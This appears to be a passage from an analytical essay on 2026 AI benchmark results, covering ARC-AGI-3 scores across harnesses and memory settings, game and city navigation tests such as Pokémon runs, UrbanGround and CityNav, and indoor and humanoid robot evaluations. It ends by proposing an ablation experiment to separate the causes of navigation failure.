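The gap between the two sets is also hard to interpret because the foundation has contradicted itself about which is harder. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) said that Opus 4.8 scored higher on the public games (4.9%) than on the semi-private games (about 1.5%) because the public games were easier by design. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games fit that explanation. But the testing policy now says, without giving a reason for the change, that the public games are harder and that semi-private scores should be higher.

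### The semi-private scores, by harness

The table lists the main semi-private results since June. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the others come from ARC Prize.

| Model | Released or tested | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | not reported |
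| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100.0 |

The adapter scores in the last column are nearly equal, so they no longer separate the leading models. Scores on the standard harness still do, and they rank the models differently. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter.

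ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness, which makes standard and adapter scores easy to mix up. GPT-5.6's 7.78% appears in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%. Claude Fable 5.2's 97.72% on that list must be an adapter score, since the model got 81.2% in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the difference in harness.

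The standard test also changed during the year. In its June announcement, ARC Prize said that GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, had often replied with only a command such as "ACTION1". Their private reasoning was discarded after every move, so almost none of their thinking reached the next turn. The foundation rewrote the prompt to tell models explicitly that their notes would carry forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000.

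The spring scores for GPT and Gemini models are therefore not quite comparable with the later ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, but some of that rise may come from a sentence in the prompt. The Claude scores are easier to compare because Claude models were already writing out their thoughts.

### From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.8 learned rules faster than Opus 4.7. In the mirror game ar25, it passed the first level in 24 actions, while Opus 4.7 needed 136. In dc22, it worked out that switches connected parts of a maze and completed three levels, but on the fourth it spent about 490 actions on five theories that contradicted one another. ARC Prize noted that Opus 4.7 had never got far enough to fail in this way.

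Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% less than two months later. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before, and that the foundation had time to test it only at high reasoning effort, not the maximum. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. The foundation attributed the model's lead to better logical reasoning.

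The lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% to 7.8%, is less certain than it looks. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the foundation tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. The score also rose twentyfold from Claude Opus 4.8, a comparison that avoids this problem because both models are from Anthropic.

### GPT-6 Astra, with and without its memory

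ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Reasoning effort greatly affected scores in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. The foundation's policy is to run each test once, so differences between scores above 98% with the adapter may be due only to chance.

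The oddest result is the 17.5% at low effort, only half of what the model achieved with no private reasoning. This is probably because a model with private reasoning turned off has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it does some of that thinking in private, and the harness discards it. At higher effort, it can apparently reason well enough from its notes to make up for the loss.

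The top row also suggests that OpenAI's two settings don't matter equally for every model. If "none" means no private reasoning, the adapter had none to retain, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter keeps the conversation.

Because of the squaring in RHAE, a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%. GPT-6 Astra's standard score of 62.7% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it failed a third of the games. It probably left some levels unfinished and also wasted moves, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

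With the adapter and maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline, which is based on people who completed the level, on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. The organization had expected a gap in efficiency between people and AI to remain even after models could finish the games.

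The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the human testers received roughly $12.78 per game they tried, before bonuses. Poor memory raised the cost further. At maximum effort, the standard run cost $26,098, compared with $17,332 for the adapter run. On games that the model solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half the tokens and were 3.66 times as fast.

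The model's notes help explain why it did as well as it did in the standard harness. It invented a shorthand for each game. One line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a three-step plan for two mechanisms of different colours. Other lines recorded the player's position and facing direction. Such notes preserve nearly all the information a planner needs by recording the state and the remaining steps.

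ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Schema imposes much the same procedure.

### Small models in the offline competition

The competition uses the fully private games and requires entries to run offline, so the commercial models can't take part. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, ahead of Fields Model and far above the 12.58% that won the 2025 trial. The winning solutions are open source. A $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

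Tufa Labs had also led at the competition's midpoint in June. According to ARC Prize (2026), that entry used Qwen 3.6 27B, a model small enough to run locally. The model played by writing Python in a live session, and it could view the game as a picture or as text and zoom in on parts of the screen. The team found that its hand-designed tools made the results worse, and credited its gains to images and better base models.

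Like the harness OpenAI had criticised, the entry also deleted its oldest messages. But variables in a live Python session can remain after the messages that created them are deleted, so the model can still use what it has stored in code.

The second- and third-place entries used Gemma-4-31B and no code. They showed the model pictures of the board and kept a running memory of its reflections. The third-place entry also had components for proposing several actions and choosing between them, but its best run used none of them.

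A small model with the right software can get far in these games. Much larger open-weight models did badly in the official tests, where ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 3.26% and an October version at 5.81%. But the competition entrants spent months preparing for one kind of game and could try their ideas on the public set, so their results are weak evidence of how the same small models would do on an unfamiliar task without that preparation.

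### Lost memory, or a new ability?

Models may already have been able to play these games in March if the harness had given them memory, or they may have gained the ability during the year. The best evidence for distinguishing these explanations comes from cases where only the memory or only the model changed.

| Model and games | Standard harness (%) | Retained reasoning and compaction (%) |
|---|---|---|
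| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Better memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 36. Memory was clearly a large part of the problem, but it can't have been all of it, because GPT-6 Astra did better with poor memory than GPT-5.6 Sol did with good memory. The two rows use different games, so this comparison between models is rough. On the semi-private games alone, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the standard score by 55 points.

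The public games allow a better comparison. *Tycho* (2026) cites an official October scorecard on which GPT-6.2 Astra, with the provider adapter, completed all 183 public levels and scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% on the same games with the same two kinds of memory, so most of the difference must come from the model.

Results from older models with good memory support the same conclusion. With OpenClaw's memory and code tools, Claude Opus 4.7 still scored only 5.2%. In Rodionov's experiment, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each worked in a continuous conversation and had the same access to Python. Every version of the agent did better with GPT-5.5, and changing the model or its reasoning effort often affected results more than changing the agent version.

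GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest case for the other reading. It scored 38.3% with memory alone but about 99% in Rodionov's agent when it could also write code. So, at least on the public games, it could work out the rules and plan efficiently when it could write them down precisely and test them in code. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 6,147 actions for the public games, about 40% fewer than the human baseline and almost exactly as many as GPT-5.6 Sol needed with Python and a written description. The newer model seems to do internally, or in its notes, much of what the older one did with code.

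The official scores for models like GPT-5.6 Sol, then, mostly reflected lost memory and missing tools, while those for Claude Opus 4.7 and its contemporaries mostly reflected something the models couldn't yet do. However, the Duke University harness has a public score of 50.2% on the community leaderboard, in an entry dated March. Some early models could evidently play many of the games with the right help, though the harness's developers already knew some of these games.

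It's also unclear how general the new ability is. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles even though the test games are secret. To test how general the ability is, Guanghan Ning used Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

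Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. The likeliest explanation is that Opus 5 improved broadly and also had extra practice at this kind of game. The same question applies to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored much higher, but no comparable Witness results are available for them.

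## 2025 to 2026: finding the way from images in games, cities and robots

Each ARC-AGI-3 game fits on one screen, and models receive it as text. A Pokémon game shows a picture of only a small part of a large world at a time, and the player has to walk through towns, forests and caves to reach a series of opponents. In early 2025, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still racing just to finish one.

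### Pokémon with and without a map

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that year after several hundred hours, with a lot of help from a harness that an independent developer had built. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* explains that the harness drew a grid over each screenshot, read the character's position and the layout of the map from the game's memory, and gave the model a map in text. The model therefore didn't have to work out where it was or where the walls were. During the run, Google's Logan Kilpatrick pointed out that Gemini had earned five badges and the next best model only three, but admitted that the other model had a different harness, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue*. The difference in badges could have come from either the model or the harness.

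Later models needed fewer steps and less help. GPT-5 completed Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, about a third of the 18,184 o3 took. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools from the harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten FireRed.

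A model that plays from screenshots alone gets no map from the harness, but it can still use what it has memorized about the game. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger Qingze Hu repeated the Fable 5 run, read the model's reasoning and found that it relied on details that weren't on the screen. Hu accepts that the result is real but doubts that vision was the main reason for it. In August, Fable 5 played Pokémon Sapphire for 2,000 turns. Hu concluded in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model had memorized walkthroughs of that game's world as completely as those for Pokémon FireRed.

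A player who has memorized the guide only has to match each picture to a place in it, which is easier than finding a way through an unknown place. For a fairer test, Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* tests the model on a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026 that is almost absent from its training data. Even that game isn't entirely new, because the player's home base is a building from FireRed.

### UrbanGround: walking through a copy of Hong Kong

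In *UrbanGround*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a walkable replica of Hong Kong from the government's three-dimensional maps. The city is hard to navigate because it is steep and its footpaths keep switching between street level and elevated walkways. Walking straight towards a destination often leads to a wall or a road barrier.

On each turn, the model receives an image of the view from its position and chooses one action. It can walk or sprint in any of four directions for up to two seconds, turn its head, jump, or open a map. The map shows the city from above and marks the model's position, but doesn't suggest a route. The simulation pauses while the model chooses its next action. A task ends after 150 actions, which allows at most five minutes of walking.

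The model's record of earlier turns contains text but no pictures. The model writes down what it sees and why it is acting, so it can remember a landmark it has described. If it didn't mention a pharmacy on the corner, it has no record of the pharmacy once it turns away.

The benchmark has 810 tasks. Some are multiple-choice questions about what is in the surroundings (recognition) or which direction it lies in (orientation). In others, the model has to navigate to a destination. The destination is visible from the start on short routes but not on long ones, which often run along several streets. The model succeeds if it ends within 15 metres of the destination. The table shows nine of the 12 models.

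| Model | Recognition (%) | Orientation (%) | Short routes (%) | Long routes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8 | 48.3 | 81.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | 31.7 | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.3 | 58.3 | 48.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0 | 46.7 | 75.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.5 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.8 | 56.7 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
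| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 | 23.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 3.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on the orientation questions than guessing, which would score 25%. The best model reached the destination on four of the 80 long routes, and all 12 models together reached it in 12 of 960 attempts.

Human testers completed every task within the same 150-action limit, so all the routes are possible. But the testers had built and checked the tasks themselves. It's unclear how often a newcomer to Hong Kong would arrive in time, since five minutes leaves little room for wrong turns.

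No results for GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or the Claude Fable models appear to be public. The scores therefore cover models from mid-2026, but not all of the strongest ones, since the list includes GPT-5.6 Luna but not GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the long routes went wrong

More than half of the long attempts ended closer to the destination than they began, which Ju and colleagues take as a sign that models often set off in a useful direction. This is weak evidence, because random wandering would also end closer nearly half the time. GPT-5.5 ended closer in 57.5% of its attempts, and its final distance from the destination averaged 98.9% of its starting distance.

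At the closest point of each attempt, GPT-5.5 had covered about a third of the distance on average, but it then lost nearly all of that progress. Stopping at the closest point wouldn't have made any of these attempts succeed, so the later loss of progress is only part of the problem.

Two of GPT-5.5's attempts show how much depends on reading the terrain correctly. In one, a hedge blocked the way. The model found the proper ramp, crossed a complicated footbridge and kept going towards the destination, but didn't reach it. In the other, it tried to cut straight across a road, ran into a barrier in the middle and kept trying to walk forward.

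Tasks with more than one destination were about as hard as the long routes. No model completed more than 3.3% of them, and on average the models reached between 6.8% and 20.7% of the stops. When the models had to follow a sequence of spoken-style directions instead, Kimi K3 did best with 42.0%.

### A closed street and a crowd

Ju and colleagues also recreated the problem of the closed bridge. In 30 tasks, a section of footpath closes after the model has set out. The model receives one notice of the closure, and the closed section stays marked on the map. Ten of the 12 models never reached the destination, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 each reached it once.

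Models rarely finish long routes even without a closure, so those success rates are a poor measure of how they handle one. A better measure is how often they respected the closure. Claude Opus 5 did so in 46.7% of the tasks, Kimi K3 in 40.0%, GPT-5.5 in 13.3% and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro in 10.0%. These figures may overstate compliance, because a model that never reached the closed section could not enter it. All the models stayed on the footpath network at least 93% of the time, but they often used the section that the notice had closed.

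With moving pedestrians on the long routes, the models bumped into someone in 76% to 90% of the tasks.

### CityNav: choosing streets without a map

*Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (Dalal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests models in CityNav, which places them at junctions in Google Street View. At each junction, the model sees one picture of each street leading away and picks a street to follow to the next junction. It has no map, and the landmarks in the pictures aren't labelled. CityNav has 100 routes of about two kilometres in each of four cities, and the model may make up to 150 decisions per route.

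Without help, GPT-4.1 completed 15% of the New York routes. Dalal and colleagues then added a series of aids, each on top of the ones before:

| Aid added | Success in New York (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| A short memory note that the model rewrites as it goes | 23 |
| A list of its earlier choices | 29 |
| A record of what it chose on earlier visits to the same junction | 35 |
| Writing out the exact location of the destination | 66 |
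| Writing out its own position and walking directions from there | 92 |

The three memory aids added 20 points. The last two added 57, although they only made the model write down what it had already learned about New York. The order in which the aids were added probably affects these figures, since directions are less useful to a model that can't keep track of what it has just done. Still, much of GPT-4.1's trouble seems to have been that it didn't use its knowledge unless prompted.

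Even with the same aids, success rates were much lower in the other three cities. These are the results for GPT-5, the newest model in the study:

| City | Average decisions per route | Success without aids (%) | Success with aids (%) | Correct choices with aids (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 44 | 54 | 94 | 83.0 |
| Vienna | 60 | 11 | 56 | 54.8 |
| Tokyo | 80 | 10 | 30 | 55.0 |
| São Paulo | 55 | 7 | 29 | 49.0 |

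A choice is correct if it shortens the remaining walk. The model can turn back after a wrong choice, so the $p^n$ formula for long tasks doesn't apply. If every wrong choice cancels one right choice, a model that chooses correctly with probability $p$ advances by $2p - 1$ junctions per decision on average. At 83% accuracy, GPT-5 would need about 67 decisions for a typical New York route, well within the limit. At 55%, it would be only 15 junctions closer after 150 decisions, far too few for Tokyo. Yet it completed 30% of the Tokyo routes, so its accuracy must have varied a lot between routes.

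New York is unusually easy to navigate from images. Many of its streets form a regular grid with plenty of signs, so a model can often work out where it is by reading two of them. Tokyo has narrow alleys, short views and signs in Japanese. Dalal and colleagues blame these for some of the cases in which a model lost track of its position and went in a loop. They also saw models stick to their first plan after the images no longer matched it.

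In CityNav, GPT-5 completed 94% of two-kilometre routes in New York without a map. In UrbanGround, newer models almost never completed a long route in Hong Kong, even with a map that showed their position. The gap is probably due to how the models move. Every option in CityNav is a real street, and choosing one takes the model safely to the next junction, whereas in UrbanGround the model has to find a walkable route itself, including any footbridges. The cities, models and limits also differ, so we can't tell from these two benchmarks how much of the gap comes from walking.

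### NavSpace: directions inside a house

*NavSpace* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2025) tests indoor navigation with 1,228 instructions like those people might give a household robot. One example is to go to the top floor and stop at the bedroom next to the stairs. Other instructions require the model to take another viewpoint, such as that of a television across the room. The model sees realistic scans of homes and can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop.

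| System | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Random actions, in their usual proportions | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2 |
| StreamVLN | 19.2 |
| NaVid | 20.0 |
| SNav | 26.0 |

The last three are small models, with about 7 billion parameters, trained specifically for navigation. All three beat GPT-5, the best general-purpose model in the test. SNav, the team's own system, had extra training on instructions about changing floors, measured movements, the order of rooms and objects, and conditions such as "if you see the keys, stop". Leaving out any one of these four types lowered its score, to between 18.4% and 22.4%. On a real four-legged robot, SNav followed 32% of the instructions and NaVid 14%.

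GPT-5 did worst on measured movements, with 3.0%. These instructions specify exactly how far to walk and how much to turn. One example, which totals 13.5 metres and three turns, takes 66 small actions. The model doesn't have to find a route, and landmarks hardly matter. As with SokoBench's corridors, the task is mostly counting, so a low "navigation" score may partly reflect poor counting rather than poor spatial ability.

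When Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-5 about scenes from its failed attempts, it sometimes judged the distance or viewpoint correctly but then chose an action that didn't match. Models that did reasonably well on VSI-Bench's questions about videos of rooms still completed almost none of these tasks.

These results are for 2025 models, and specialised systems no longer have such a clear lead in robotics more generally. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts two language models at the top of its robot-control index, ahead of every specialised system. Playground sells robot evaluations and mostly measures skills other than navigation, so this doesn't show that language models would now beat specialised systems on NavSpace.

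### A humanoid in a room

The only recent evidence about the strongest models comes from tests in a much smaller space than a city. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

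| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, but handling objects was far harder. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect, though, at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

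Walking across a room is closer to UrbanGround's short routes than to its long ones, and the practice scenes let the models write and correct their own movement code. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the city scores from August hold for the models of November.

Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation tasks when they supervise a ready-made controller or have simple tools for orientation. This fits the contrast between CityNav, which handles the walking, and UrbanGround, which doesn't.

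### Why the car factory is a different test

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. In its best-known result, a humanoid called Apollo 2 worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, taking metal brackets from bulk bins and putting them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) explains that one model tracked the overall process while another moved the arms and hands. Google didn't disclose the number of trials or how long the task took.

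This is a demanding test of seeing and gripping, but hardly one of navigation. The bins and containers are at a known workplace, the production line sets the order of the parts, and packing one bracket has little effect on how to pick up the next. A model in an unfamiliar city can't see its destination, has to work out the order of its moves, and changes what it can see with each move. A system could be excellent at either job and useless at the other, like the language models that crossed every room but couldn't load a dishwasher.

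The same robot model also doesn't reach 96% on every task. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. These are large improvements, since the previous model scored zero on the first and last. But the spread in these results suggests that success in one trained task is a poor guide to success in another, even on the same table.

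### Four possible causes

A model that gets lost in UrbanGround may have misread an image, lost its sense of direction, forgotten where it had been or failed to change a plan that wasn't working.

Of these explanations, misreading pictures is the least convincing as the main cause. All 12 models answered at least 75% of the recognition questions correctly, and their scores barely correlated with success on short routes (about 0.1). Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest recognition score but was among the worst at navigating. Ju and colleagues also repeated the tasks at dusk, when signs and shopfronts are harder to see. The models' average accuracy on questions fell from 66.4% to 56.7%, but average success on short routes fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

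That doesn't rule out vision problems entirely. The recognition questions are about things like shops, and a model that can name a bank may not see that a low railing blocks the way to it. The researchers also didn't repeat the long routes at dusk.

The evidence for lost orientation is better. No model got more than 58.3% of the orientation questions right, and earlier tests of viewpoint had found the same weakness. GPT-5.5 scored only 40.0% on orientation but completed three quarters of the short routes, possibly because a poor sense of direction does less harm when the destination stays in sight. On the long routes, the map showed the model where it was, but the model still had to match the map to the street in front of it.

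Losing memory clearly hurts models in some settings. CityNav's memory aids more than doubled GPT-4.1's success rate, and better memory settings greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3. UrbanGround deletes old pictures, so the models tested on it may have had the same problem. A very small test of robot control, reported in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, also suggests that memory matters. The full system put blocks into a box in all four layouts, but in only two after the testers removed its record of earlier actions. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempt to place it.

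Poor replanning may also explain the repetition, the ignored closures and the models that stuck to their first plan in CityNav, but the other causes can produce the same behaviour. A model that keeps walking into a barrier may be unable to think of another route, may not see the barrier, or may not remember that it has already tried that way.

Based on these results, I think orientation and replanning account for more of the failure on long routes than recognition does, with memory somewhere in between. The published experiments can't establish this.

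### An experiment that could separate them

The 80 long routes in UrbanGround would be a good place to find out. Researchers could give one model four kinds of help, separately and in every combination:

- **Vision:** a written description of the view, including which ways are open and which are blocked.
- **Orientation:** a compass and the direction of the destination.
- **Memory:** all earlier pictures and reasoning, and the path walked so far drawn on the map.
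- **Replanning:** a list of the streets and footbridges to use, which the software updates when the model leaves the route or a path closes.

The last aid should not include instructions such as "turn left here", because those would also solve the orientation problem. UrbanGround's software already has navigation and location commands that Ju and colleagues withheld from the models, so some of this would need little extra work.

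Adding one aid at a time isn't enough. Suppose success requires all four abilities, and the model has an independent 50% chance of managing each. It would complete $0.5^4$, or about 6%, of the 80 routes. Perfect help with one ability would raise that to only 12.5%, or five more routes. Removing one aid from a model that had all four would lower its success from 100% to 50%, or by 40 routes, so removals would be much more informative. Testing all 16 combinations of aids would take 1,280 runs per model.

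If success fell sharply only when the compass was missing, the main cause of failure would be losing track of direction. If the model still failed with all four aids, the problem would be with walking itself, for example judging how far a two-second step goes.

This experiment should use a current model. OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply in two months, even in the standard harness, and nobody has yet published results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on the 80 long routes without any help.
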